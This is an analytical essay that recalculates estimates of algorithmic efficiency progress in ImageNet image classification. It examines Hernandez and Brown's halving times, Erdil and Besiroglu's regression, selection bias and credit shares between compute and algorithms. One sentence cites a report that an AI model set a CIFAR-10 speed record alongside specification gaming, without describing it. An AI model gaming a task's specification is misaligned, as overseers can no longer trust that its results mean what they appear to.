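Astral Codex Ten puts her assumption at about 30% a year, against an estimate from later data that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. The post attributes the error to the easy target, which Erdil and Besiroglu argued makes progress look slow. Her discount also contributed. Without it, the ImageNet rate is a 16-month halving time, or a gain of 68% a year, which would have been closer. On a logarithmic scale, the discount explains just under a third of the shortfall, and the ImageNet rate explains the rest. That is consistent with gains that grow with the budget. But the later estimate also covers a different period and mostly different kinds of models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of budget from the effects of those changes.

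Epoch AI's 2023 model for forecasting transformative AI uses a faster vision rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a halving time of nine months, from Erdil and Besiroglu's regression on published vision models. The appendix gives 0.55 instead, but it may be out of date, because that value and its spread match an internal poll that Epoch AI used before switching to the vision estimate.

The model then multiplies the vision rate by a factor for how much faster or slower progress might be in potentially transformative systems. This factor also came from an internal poll, and its median is about two thirds. Multiplying the rate of 0.4 by this median lengthens the halving time to around 14 months. Another setting limits the total improvement in algorithms. The model doesn't make the gain depend on the training budget, even though its projections start with runs of roughly 10^25 FLOP. The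 staff who answered the poll may have considered scale, but a single multiplier can't represent a gain that changes as budgets grow.

The vision rate was still in use in October 2026. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI research done by AI could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. In his model, this requires efficiency to grow faster than research effort, among other conditions. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 on a natural-logarithm scale, and that research staff grow at 0.86 on the same scale. The ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

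The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates:

| What the estimate covers | Rate per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run language models, inferred from prices | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Training compute for language models | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Training compute for ImageNet classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Training compute for language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |

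Tadepalli gives the first estimate the most weight because his model depends on the cost of running AI researchers, not of training them. The vision rate equals the average of the whole pool, so dropping it and rescaling the other weights would leave the average at 0.92. Replacing it with the 16-month rate of 0.52 a year would lower the average to 0.85 and the ratio to 0.99, just under the threshold. Tadepalli's 95% interval for the ratio, 0.45 to 2.52, is far wider than this change. He finds that the rate of efficiency progress contributes more to the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion than all his other inputs combined.

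The last row, from Gundlach and colleagues, makes a bigger difference. They found a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. If Tadepalli had used their full gain, that row would be about 0.80 and the ratio about 1.2.

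## The same measurement at ResNet-50 accuracy

Forecasters who apply one vision rate at every budget assume, among other things, that the rate doesn't depend on the target accuracy. Hernandez and Brown checked this only once in image classification. They repeated their measurement at ResNet-50's level, 92.9% top-5 accuracy, and reported that EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger relative of EfficientNet-b0, reached it with 10 times less compute than ResNet-50. They put the halving time at 17 months, compared with 16 at AlexNet's accuracy. They had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the target and were surprised that the two numbers were so close.

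They also called the check "shallow", which is fair because it compares only two networks, while the AlexNet measurement compared sixteen. It therefore can't show whether ResNet-50 was the network that needed the least training compute to reach 92.9% in 2015, or whether EfficientNet-b1 was in 2019. ResNet-50's training budget is only about five times AlexNet's. The published numbers are also inconsistent.

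### Recalculating the gain

OpenAI's table of records lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1. The first figure is about 23 times the second, but the table gives the reduction as 10.

The entry for ResNet-50 is about right. Multiplying 3.86 billion operations per image by the number of images processed in 90 epochs, and by the usual factor of three, gives 15.4 teraflop/s-days.

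The entry for EfficientNet-b1 is too small. The network took 71 epochs to reach the target, according to figures its designers gave Hernandez and Brown. If 0.75 included the factor of three, EfficientNet-b1 would need 0.24 billion operations per image, fewer than the 0.39 billion of the smaller EfficientNet-b0. Without the factor, the entry implies 0.71 billion, which fits the 0.70 billion that Tan and Le list. So the entry almost certainly leaves out the backward pass. With the factor restored:

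71 epochs × 1.28 million images × 0.70 billion operations × 3 = 1.9 × 10^17 FLOP, or 2.2 teraflop/s-days

By this calculation the gain is 7.0-fold using 15.4 for ResNet-50, or 7.7-fold using the table's 17.

OpenAI's table also misdates ResNet-50, listing it at 10 January 2015 when the paper appeared in December 2015. Hernandez and Brown seem to have used the later date when measuring the compute needed to run a network. They report that EfficientNet-b0 matches ResNet-50's accuracy with 10 times fewer operations per image, and count this as three and a half years of progress, with a halving time of 13 months. Because the start dates differ, a tenfold gain between the same two papers has a halving time of 17 months for training a network and 13 months for running one.

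The table below recalculates the training figure for each version of the gain and both dates.

| Gain from ResNet-50 to EfficientNet-b1 | Halving time from January 2015 (months) | Halving time from December 2015 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 (recalculated) | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| 7.7 (recalculated, with the table's 17) | 17.9 | 14.1 |
| 10 (as published) | 15.8 | 12.5 |
| 23 (ratio of the table's entries) | 11.7 | 9.2 |

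With the correct date, the halving time is between 12.5 and 15 months. This range excludes the 9-month value because that value depends on the missing factor of three.

The same formula gives 15.4 months at AlexNet's accuracy. The corrected numbers agree about as well as the published ones did, because the early date lengthened the halving time and the larger gain shortened it.

This agreement is weak evidence that the rate is the same at both targets, because the two halving times cover different periods. Between December 2015 and May 2019, the largest efficiency gain at AlexNet's accuracy rose from 4.3-fold (GoogLeNet) to 44-fold (EfficientNet-b0), a halving time of 12.4 months. Progress at ResNet-50's accuracy was therefore probably a little slower over the same period.

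The result also depends on how long ResNet-50 trained. The target is roughly ResNet-50's final accuracy, so its compute count includes all 90 epochs, as AlexNet's did. If its last 28 epochs added as little accuracy as AlexNet's, leaving them out would cut the efficiency gain to about 4.8-fold and lengthen the halving time to 18 months.

### One pair of designs at two targets

Hernandez and Brown's data include ResNets and EfficientNets at both accuracies, so they allow a rough calculation of whether one method's gain over the other changes with the training budget, which a halving time doesn't show.

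| | At AlexNet's accuracy | At ResNet-50's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8 epochs, 3.86 billion operations per image | 90 epochs, 3.86 billion |
| EfficientNet | b0: 4 epochs, 0.39 billion | b1: 71 epochs, 0.70 billion |
| EfficientNet's gain | 20 | 7 |

The full-sized ResNet-50 is too big for the easy target, and shrinking it made it 2.1 times more efficient there. Compared with the shrunken version, EfficientNet-b0's gain at the easy target is 9.4-fold. The gain falls to about 7-fold at ResNet-50 accuracy, while the ResNet's training budget grows 24-fold, which gives a log-log slope of roughly −0.1. If the full-sized ResNet-50 is used at both targets, the gain appears to shrink by almost two thirds.

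That slope is too uncertain to extrapolate. If EfficientNet-b0 had needed 5 epochs instead of 4, its gain would have been 7.5-fold and the line would be nearly flat. The calculation provides no evidence that EfficientNet's advantage grows with the budget, but it covers budgets spanning little more than one order of magnitude.

### Records in dollars and minutes

DAWNBench, a Stanford competition, used almost the same target. It opened in November 2017 and ranked entries by the time and cost of training to 93% top-5 accuracy, according to *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018). Hernandez and Brown cite a 184-fold fall in cost, from $2,323 to $12.60. They date the cheaper run to September 2017, before the competition opened, but the results table from Stanford DAWN gives the date as September 2018.

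Little of the 184-fold fall in cost can be confidently credited to algorithms. The expensive run, Stanford's own, trained ResNet-152, a much deeper network than ResNet-50, for 13 days on four graphics cards. Another Stanford run from the same month cost $1,113 on different cards, and measuring from that run would halve the fall. By March 2018, Google had trained ResNet-50 for $82 on one of its Cloud TPUs, a chip built for neural networks. That was already 28 times cheaper than the expensive run, with a smaller network and newer hardware.

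The remaining 6.5-fold reduction in training cost came on what the table lists as the same type of machine. Training time fell 4.5-fold in six months, from about 12.4 hours to 2.7, and the hourly price fell by 30%. Even the speed-up may partly reflect software that kept the chip busier.

Some DAWNBench entrants did reduce the number of operations. Howard (2018), in *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes*, describes training ResNet-50 on small images first and larger ones later. Small images take fewer operations to process, and the network can learn from them early in training. His team also tested the network on whole rectangular photographs instead of square central crops, which cut the time to reach 93% by 23%.

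Alibaba's later entry took the resizing further. According to *Towards Scalable Distributed Training of Deep Learning on Public Cloud Clusters* (2020), it reached the target in 28 epochs: 13 with images 96 pixels wide, 11 at 128, 3 at 224 and 1 at 288. The number of operations per image rises with the square of the width, so these 28 epochs take about as much compute as 10.6 at the standard 224 pixels. The usual 90 epochs at that width take about 8.5 times as much.

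By this calculation, a 2015 network with a newer training recipe needed slightly less compute than EfficientNet-b1 to reach about the same accuracy. The comparison is loose because the entrants may have tested on larger images. But it suggests that the best methods of the time could achieve more than the 7-fold gain, especially if EfficientNet-b1 would have benefited from the same recipe.

DAWNBench's data end in March 2020, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) recommends replacing it with MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measured the time to train ResNet-50 to 75.9% top-1 accuracy. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, MLPerf's closed division fixes the network to compare hardware and software, while its open division also allows changes to the network or the training.

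An open-division entry from 2022 comes close to isolating the training recipe. Shah, Khudia and Tang, in *MosaicML Satisfies the Need for Speed with MLPerf Results*, report that changes such as gradual resizing cut training time 4.6-fold, from 110.5 minutes to 23.8, with the same network on the same eight chips. However, a slow baseline can make a recipe look better than it is. Nvidia took 28.7 minutes on the same hardware without those methods, using faster software and settings tuned for the benchmark.

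Speed records on ImageNet have since become rare. In an earlier MLPerf round, NVIDIA reported training ResNet-50 in 11 seconds by spreading the run over a very large number of chips. MLPerf last offered the task in version 4.1, from late 2024, and the records that NVIDIA (2026) lists from the June 2026 round include no image classifier. One 2026 image classification record was set on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Anthropic's model Fable cut the training time from 1.98 seconds to 1.83, again by shrinking images. The run is far too small to extend the ImageNet series.

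### AlgoPerf

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that fixes the network, the dataset and the hardware. Entrants may change only the training algorithm, which includes the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the choice of batches. Fixing the network excludes better architectures, the main source of EfficientNet-b1's gain. The score depends on how long training takes to reach a target accuracy, which penalises an optimiser whose steps take longer to compute.

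Two of its tasks use ImageNet, one to train ResNet-50 and the other to train a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into patches and relates them by attention. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, analysed the first competition, held in 2024. On the vision transformer, the overall winner among entries allowed to try five settings per task used 43% of the time limit, against 91% for the baseline, a 2.1-fold speed-up. On ResNet-50, only one entry reached the target reliably, and it needed 97% of the time allowed. Years of work on ResNet-50 had already produced well-tuned settings that general-purpose optimisers struggled to match.

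The next round was stricter, requiring each entry to use one group of settings for nine different tasks. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the 13 entries tested reached the ResNet-50 target of 77.4% top-1, but four reached the vision transformer's target of 77.3%.

They then raised the permitted error by a tenth, which lowers both accuracy targets by about 2.3 points. Six entries now reached the ResNet-50 target, one of them in 11% of the time limit. On the vision transformer, the order of the entries changed:

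| Entry | Share of time limit at 77.3% | Share of time limit at 75.0% |
|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Muon | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 1 | 0.91 | 0.27 |

Schedule-Free AdamW is almost twice as fast as NAdamW at reaching the lower target, but 15 to 18% slower at reaching the higher one, which is 2.3 points above it. The network, data and hardware are the same in both comparisons. Schedule-Free AdamW averages the network's parameters during training and doesn't need a planned decline in the learning rate, which may explain why it reaches moderate accuracy so early.

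## A regression on published models and its nine-month halving time

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to measure algorithmic progress without first choosing a target accuracy, which Hernandez and Brown had needed to do. They collected published results and fitted a single equation to all of them, relating accuracy to the year, the training compute and the number of training images. From it they estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, compared with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Their paper appeared in 2022, and they last revised it in 2023.

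Over the seven years from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a nine-month halving time corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 670-fold, compared with 44-fold for a 16-month halving time.

### Which models they included

The dataset has 124 models tested on ImageNet-1k. Few papers report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu calculated it, mainly by counting operations. They took at most three of the top models from any one paper.

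The regression excludes re-implementations of earlier networks because the researchers considered the reported accuracies unreliable and thought newer software might give the re-implementations an advantage. It also excludes all models produced by automated architecture search, which the researchers expected to scale differently.

These rules leave little overlap with the models behind the 44-fold measurement. Hernandez and Brown relied almost entirely on re-implementations, and their last record holder, EfficientNet, came from an architecture search. Taking the top models from each paper also favours large versions of a design, whereas small networks set most of the records at AlexNet's accuracy. The regression also includes vision transformers pretrained on at least hundreds of millions of other images.

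### The equation

In the equation, a model can fall short because it had too little compute or too few images. Erdil and Besiroglu represent each limit with a logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. They multiply the two:

top-1 accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on logarithmic scales. With the fitted values,

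C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute / AlexNet's compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images / ImageNet-1k's images)

AlexNet's compute here is 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. For AlexNet itself the year terms and the logarithms are all zero, so the equation gives σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.71 × 0.86, or 61%. The true figure is about 63%. (The paper at one point lists AlexNet's accuracy as 36.7, which is its error rate.)

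The next table applies the equation to a network trained only on ImageNet-1k.

| Year | With AlexNet's compute | With 1,000 times as much | With unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 60.7% | 75.0% | 85.6% |
| 2022 | 81.0% | 85.3% | 87.8% |

With enough compute, σ(C) approaches 1, so accuracy can't exceed σ(D), the value in the last column. Only more images or a later year can raise this cap.

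Experiments also show this kind of limit. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) trained models of many sizes on different numbers of images, then tested how well each could classify ImageNet photographs after seeing ten labelled examples per category. With 30 million training images, one of the larger models peaked at 72% accuracy and fell to 67% when trained ten times longer. With 3 billion images, the same model reached 81.5%.

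The compute term also resembles results from controlled experiments. When C is large, 1 − σ(C) is close to e^(−C), so the errors caused by limited compute follow a power law with an exponent of 0.154. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of them. Zhai and colleagues found that their models' error followed a power law over more than two orders of magnitude of compute, flattening at both ends.

### From the coefficients to nine months

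Each year adds 0.159 to C, and doubling the compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. The halving time is the time in which the year term adds as much as one doubling:

halving time = ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or 8.1 months

Erdil and Besiroglu report 8.95 months instead because they averaged the halving times from a bootstrap, which refits the equation to many random resamples of the models. Some resamples give very slow progress, and their long halving times raise the average.

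The paper also describes algorithms as expanding effective compute by "100.96%" a year, which is easy to mistake for a doubling. The figure is the year coefficient divided by the compute coefficient, so it is in natural-log units and means that effective compute grows by a factor of e^1.0096, or about 2.7, each year. If it only doubled each year, the halving time would be 12 months.

The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 3.55 to 25.40 months. Over seven years, a halving time of 25.40 months gives a 10-fold efficiency gain, and one of 3.55 months gives a 13 million-fold gain. The interval is itself approximate. Erdil and Besiroglu used 100 resamples for the coefficients, and if they did the same for the halving time, only two or three refits determine each end.

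Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) point out in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that the interval includes 16 months, so the two measurements don't contradict each other. They still give two reasons to expect their own figure to be shorter. First, AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which they think makes progress look slow. Second, Hernandez and Brown ran old networks with modern software, so better libraries and compilers would have helped the old networks too, and the comparison would miss that part of progress.

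The software argument doesn't fit how either team counted compute, because faster software doesn't change the number of operations. Faster software could matter only for models whose compute Erdil and Besiroglu inferred from training time on known hardware. For these models, they often assumed that the chips ran at 30% of peak speed, so a run that finished sooner because of better software would count as using less compute.

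The difference more likely comes from the training recipe. Hernandez and Brown trained nearly all their networks with the same standard settings. A published result includes whatever its designers did to raise accuracy, such as distorting the training images in new ways, and the year coefficient includes all of it as algorithmic progress.

In a reply to readers under *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one of the two researchers says that people can adapt their models to ImageNet in ways that don't help with other images. Some of this adaptation would show up in the regression as algorithmic progress. He advises against using point estimates of about a doubling per year to forecast when much more general AI will arrive.

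### What the data can support

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they had little data. Their equation has seven quantities to estimate, and very different combinations of values fit the 124 models about equally well. Depending on the exact version of the equation, one of these other combinations fit best in 2% to 5% of the resamples, which greatly widened the standard errors.

The data coefficients are especially hard to estimate because more than half of the models trained on the same dataset, ImageNet-1k. Without further restrictions, about 5% of resamples gave these coefficients unrealistic values, so Erdil and Besiroglu added a mild penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Pre-training on a larger dataset and then fine-tuning on ImageNet also isn't quite equivalent to training on more ImageNet images. Erdil and Besiroglu tried to correct for this difference, but the correction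 didn't improve the fit.

They also assumed that algorithms improved at the same rate every year. They would have preferred to estimate a separate efficiency level for each year, but most of their models come from the later years, so the estimates would have been too noisy. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace really was constant. The 2023 revision adds that the equation may not hold far outside the range of compute and data it was fitted to.

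### The compute gain is the same at every budget by assumption

Suppose a 2012 method has a budget of C₁₂ and a method from t years later matches its accuracy with a budget of C₁₂₊ₜ, using the same images. Leaving aside the small improvement in the data term, their values of C must be equal:

0.154 × ln(C₁₂) = 0.159 × t + 0.154 × ln(C₁₂₊ₜ)

Rearranging gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C₁₂ / C₁₂₊ₜ = e^(0.159 × t / 0.154)

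The gain does not depend on the training budget. After five years it is about 170-fold whether the old method used 10^17 FLOP or 10^23. This would be true for any values of the two coefficients, because the equation gives methods from every year the same exponent on compute. In the power-law formula for the gain, p therefore equals q by assumption, whatever the data.

The published equation has no term for the year multiplied by the logarithm of compute, which would let the gain vary with the budget. The regression therefore can't show whether the gain grows, shrinks or stays constant as the budget increases.

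Erdil and Besiroglu discuss scale dependence, giving the example of a sorting method with a large fixed overhead, which can be slower than its rivals on short lists but faster on long ones. They also cite an experiment in which a miniature vision transformer, given the compute of a 1989 convolutional network, performed poorly. They therefore used each model at the size its designers published, where its advantages should be visible. This makes the data fairer, but it doesn't let the estimated gain vary with size.

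If newer methods scale better, the year coefficient would include part of that advantage, because later models also tend to be larger. Gundlach and colleagues raise this concern about estimates of progress over time. The nine-month rate would then be an average over the budgets researchers used, too fast for small budgets and too slow for large ones.

Adding the missing term probably wouldn't have settled the matter. A reader of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* asked a closely related question, whether compute and algorithms multiply each other's benefits or can replace each other. The reply was that the equation assumes they can replace each other, and that the data can't test this. Researchers in any given year use fairly similar budgets. The budgets vary enough to separate the effect of the year from the effect of compute, but very few models combine old methods with large budgets or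 new methods with small ones. An interaction between compute and algorithms would be visible mainly in such models.

Studies of other AI systems have the same difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from benchmark scores, reports that it had too few starting models across several orders of magnitude of compute to analyse whether progress depends on scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that statistical models tend to assume that progress does not depend on scale, while studies that follow a fixed target over time have too little good data to identify whether it does.

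### Why harder targets seem to show faster progress

An appendix to the paper appears to contradict all this. It lists a halving time for each of five target accuracies, and the hardest target has by far the shortest:

| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time in the paper (months) | Recalculated for 2017, ImageNet-1k only (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 7.4 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 6.7 |
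| 84% | 5.35 | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.67 | out of reach |

Harder targets need larger budgets, so one could read the middle column as evidence that algorithmic gains grow with scale. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) cites the list to show how much the choice of target matters.

The last column shows where the pattern comes from. It uses only the published coefficients and assumes that the number of images stays fixed. If P is the target and s is the cap on accuracy, σ(D), then the logarithm of the required compute falls each year by

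[0.159 + 0.019 × s(1 − s)/(s − P)] / 0.154

The first term is the ordinary compute gain, and the second comes from the slow rise of the cap. Just below the cap, a small gain in accuracy takes an enormous amount of compute, so even a tiny rise in the cap saves a lot of compute. As P approaches s, the denominator s − P approaches zero and the rate grows without limit.

In 2017 the cap was 86.7%. With that cap, the formula matches the paper's first four values to within a tenth of a month, so they evidently come from the fitted equation rather than separate measurements at each target. A target of 88% is above that cap, and with the rounded coefficients the cap doesn't reach 88% until about the start of 2023. A halving time of 0.67 months occurs when the cap has only just passed the target.

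The effect nearly disappears with more images. With 3 billion training images, the cap in 2017 would be about 91%, and the halving time at 88% would be 6.3 months. The target is as hard as before, but it is no longer close to the cap set by the data. The very fast rate therefore isn't evidence that compute gains grow with the budget.

The smaller differences between the other targets depend on the coefficient of 0.019, which represents better use of data over time. Its 95% interval runs from −0.036 to 0.089. If the true value is zero, the second term vanishes and the halving time is 8.1 months at every target below the cap. If the true value is negative, progress is slower at harder targets.

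The list also undermines the first reason for expecting a shorter halving time than Hernandez and Brown's. Their target, AlexNet's accuracy, is close to the 60% row, where the regression gives a halving time of 7.7 months. Raising the target to 80% shortens this by only one month. According to the regression, then, their easier target explains very little of the difference between nine months and 16. The rest must come from which models each team used, how those models were trained, or chance.

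### Budgets that depend on the quality of the algorithm

Selection bias also affects the estimate, even if the equation has the right form. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) describes the problem for *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by a team that included Erdil and Besiroglu. That study also treats algorithmic progress as a steady yearly improvement, which implies that everyone working in the same year has equally good methods. But some laboratories are ahead of others, and a laboratory can choose how much compute or data to use after learning how good its methods are.

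Whitfill works through the case of data, ignoring limits on model size and the error that no amount of data removes. In simplified notation, the true relationship is

ln(error) = constant − β × [ln(data) + hidden quality] − β_year × year

The regression includes the data and the year but not the hidden quality. The rate of progress is β_year/β. If laboratories with better methods also use more data within each year, the regression attributes the effect of their methods to data, so its estimate of β is too high and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If they use less data, the error reverses and the estimated rate is too high. Whitfill proves this under mild conditions, mainly that datasets have been growing and that the negative correlation between method quality and data use isn't too strong.

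The correlation could plausibly be positive or negative. A company that is good at collecting data may also be good at designing algorithms. But a company with much better algorithms could release the best model with a modest dataset, and would have little reason to pay for a larger one.

To estimate the size of the bias, Whitfill took the real dataset sizes and dates from the language-model study and simulated the errors, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression gave a rate of 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that the exact figures depend on how much he let quality vary between laboratories. If the vision estimate were off by the same proportions, the true halving time could be between about 3 and 19 months.

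He also compares the regression with experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed, so that hidden quality can't interfere. Those experiments give a β of about 0.37, while the language-model regression gave about 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference means the study overstated progress roughly ninefold, although Whitfill stresses that the two numbers could differ for many other reasons. Epoch AI's post, whose author worked on the language-model study, calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

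Whitfill says that his argument applies to almost all estimates of this kind, and the vision regression has the same structure, though the direction of its bias is harder to work out. Large companies often had both the biggest budgets and the best training recipes, which would make progress look too slow. One of the replies under *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a bias in the same direction. Techniques for large models often do worse than older methods at small sizes, and few people try to make new methods work well there, so the data make compute look more important than it is.

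Other patterns in the field would instead make progress look too fast. MobileNet and ShuffleNet combined good ideas with deliberately small compute budgets. Publication probably adds to the bias, since a model trained with little compute needs a clever method to be worth a paper, while one trained with a lot can attract attention with its accuracy alone. Leaving out architecture search and keeping only each paper's top models removed some of these small, efficient networks, but not the effect of publication.

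Whitfill's comparison with experiments can also be made for vision, using the models that Zhai and colleagues trained on 3 billion images. From one of their small models to one of their largest, training compute rose about 2,300-fold, and accuracy in the test with ten examples per category rose from 44.5% to 83.3%. On the regression's scale, this gives a compute coefficient of 0.24, or 0.30 after allowing for the cap set by the data. Both are higher than the fitted 0.154, which suggests that the regression underestimates the contribution of compute and overestimates that of algorithms.

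But the regression uses accuracy after fine-tuning on the full ImageNet dataset, which seems to rise more slowly. Zhai and colleagues' largest model beat an earlier record model by more than 5 points in the ten-example test, but by only 1.9 points after full fine-tuning. On the logistic scale, the second gain is about half the first. Halving the experimental coefficient gives 0.12 to 0.15, close to the regression's value.

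This comparison is too rough to show the direction of the bias. But it shows no sign of a gap as large as the ninefold one in language models, so it gives no strong reason to lengthen or shorten the nine-month estimate. Whitfill recommends experiments in which the researcher, rather than the laboratory's own success, determines how much compute each algorithm gets. Such experiments could also test whether the gain changes with the budget, since Erdil and Besiroglu had to assume that it doesn't.

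## How the share credited to algorithms fell as compute grew

Erdil and Besiroglu also used their equation to divide the credit for better accuracy between algorithms, compute and data. They credited algorithms with 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 in 2015, but only 25% of a later improvement between two networks from 2016 and 2019. Most of this fall comes from faster growth in compute. It isn't evidence that researchers were running out of ideas, because the equation assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate every year.

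### Dividing the credit

The equation's inputs are the year (which stands for algorithms), the training compute and the number of training images. Because the equation isn't a simple sum, how much each input contributes depends on which others have already changed. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. They start from the older model and change one input at a time to the newer model's value, noting how much the predicted accuracy rises at each step. They repeat this for every possible order and average each input's contributions.

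Two inputs are enough to show how it works. Take a network from 2015 with five times AlexNet's compute and the same training images, which roughly describes ResNet-50. The fitted equation predicts these accuracies:

| | AlexNet's compute | Five times AlexNet's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 methods | 60.7% | 64.8% |
| 2015 methods | 68.8% | 72.0% |

If the year changes first, it adds 8.1 points, and the extra compute then adds 3.2. If compute changes first, it adds 4.1 points, and the year then adds 7.2. Averaged over the two orders, algorithms contribute about 7.6 of the 11.3 points (67%) and compute about 3.7 (33%). With data as a third input, there are six orders to average instead of two.

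All four accuracies are predictions, and for larger models some of the steps are far from anything researchers have tried. Epoch AI estimates that ViT-H/14, a vision transformer from 2020, used 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP of training compute, about 9,100 times as much as AlexNet. One step in that comparison applies the methods of 2012 with this entire budget and the same images as before, and the equation predicts an accuracy of 78%.

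### The published shares

Erdil and Besiroglu did the calculation twice, once with accuracy, P, and once with its log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). On the log-odds scale, a gain from 90% to 95% is more than three times as large as one from 60% to 65%. The table gives the algorithmic share on both scales, but the compute and data shares only in log-odds. BiT-L is a large convolutional network that Google pre-trained on a much bigger image collection than ImageNet-1k, and ViT-e is a larger successor to ViT-H/14.

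| Improvement | Algorithms (accuracy) | Algorithms (log-odds) | Compute (log-odds) | Data (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 40% | 43% | 17% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 35% | 34% | 43% | 22% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30% | 29% | 42% | 30% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 24% | 50% | 26% |

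The choice of scale makes little difference, but both versions use the same fitted coefficients, so comparing them doesn't test the coefficients.

Epoch AI summarizes the results as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. This is close to the split for the whole period from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, which is 44% compute, 44% algorithms and 12% data on the accuracy scale, but it doesn't describe the shorter comparisons well. Data gets no credit in the comparisons of AlexNet with ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101, because all three networks trained on the same images. It gets between a fifth and a third of the credit in the comparisons that start from ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101.

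Erdil and Besiroglu add that algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones. This correctly describes the shares, but the shares depend on how fast compute grew as well as on how fast algorithms improved.

### The same pattern from a constant rate

In the equation, each year of better algorithms adds 0.159 to the compute term C, and each unit of ln(compute) adds 0.154. If we ignore data and the curvature of the equation, the credit is proportional to these additions:

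algorithmic share = 0.159 × years / [0.159 × years + 0.154 × ln(growth in compute)]

Five years of algorithmic progress add 0.795 whatever happens to compute. The share of the credit still varies widely:

| Growth in compute over five years | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10-fold | 69% |
| 100-fold | 53% |
| 1,000-fold | 43% |
| 10,000-fold | 36% |

A high share can therefore reflect little growth in compute, with no faster invention at all. The same formula can also be written in terms of doubling times:

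algorithmic share = doubling time of compute / (doubling time of compute + halving time from algorithms)

The two coefficients imply a halving time of 8.1 months. According to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), the training compute of milestone vision models doubled about every 6.0 months between 2009 and 2022. At these rates, algorithms get 43% of the credit and compute gets 57%. The split is much less certain than the published percentages suggest. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 3.55 to 25.40 months, and the algorithmic share would be 63% at the low end and 19% at the high end.

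The formula comes close to the published shares for individual models, even though it uses the same rate of algorithmic progress throughout. In the next table the published shares leave out data and divide the remaining credit between algorithms and compute. (The last one is on the log-odds scale.)

| Improvement | Years | Growth in compute | Share from the formula | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
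| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 3.2 | 5-fold | 67% | 65% |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 8.1 | 9,100-fold | 48% | 50% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 4.9 | 1,800-fold | 40% | 44% |

Compute doubled about every 16 months between AlexNet and ResNet-50, and about every five and a half months between ResNet-50 and ViT-H/14. The faster growth is enough to explain nearly all of the fall in the share credited to algorithms relative to compute.

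The share also fell for language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the same method to pairs of models. It credited algorithms with about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 network, but only 19% of the improvement between the same 2012 network and GPT-3, one of the largest language models of its time. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, the share was 7%.

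*Algorithmic progress in language models* also checked whether progress had slowed, which the vision study didn't have enough data to do. The researchers let the rate of progress differ before and after a chosen year, and repeated the test with several different years. Progress was never slower in the later period, and was usually slightly faster. They concluded that compute had simply grown faster than algorithms improved. The test could easily miss a modest change in the rate, as the paper acknowledges, but it doesn't support the idea that the share fell because algorithmic progress slowed.

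### Whether compute was scarce

A large share for algorithms in the decomposition supports the claim that compute grew slowly. People sometimes take it as a sign that compute was scarce, which can also mean that the shortage pushed researchers towards efficiency or that the resulting gains wouldn't carry over to large budgets. The decomposition doesn't support either of those claims.

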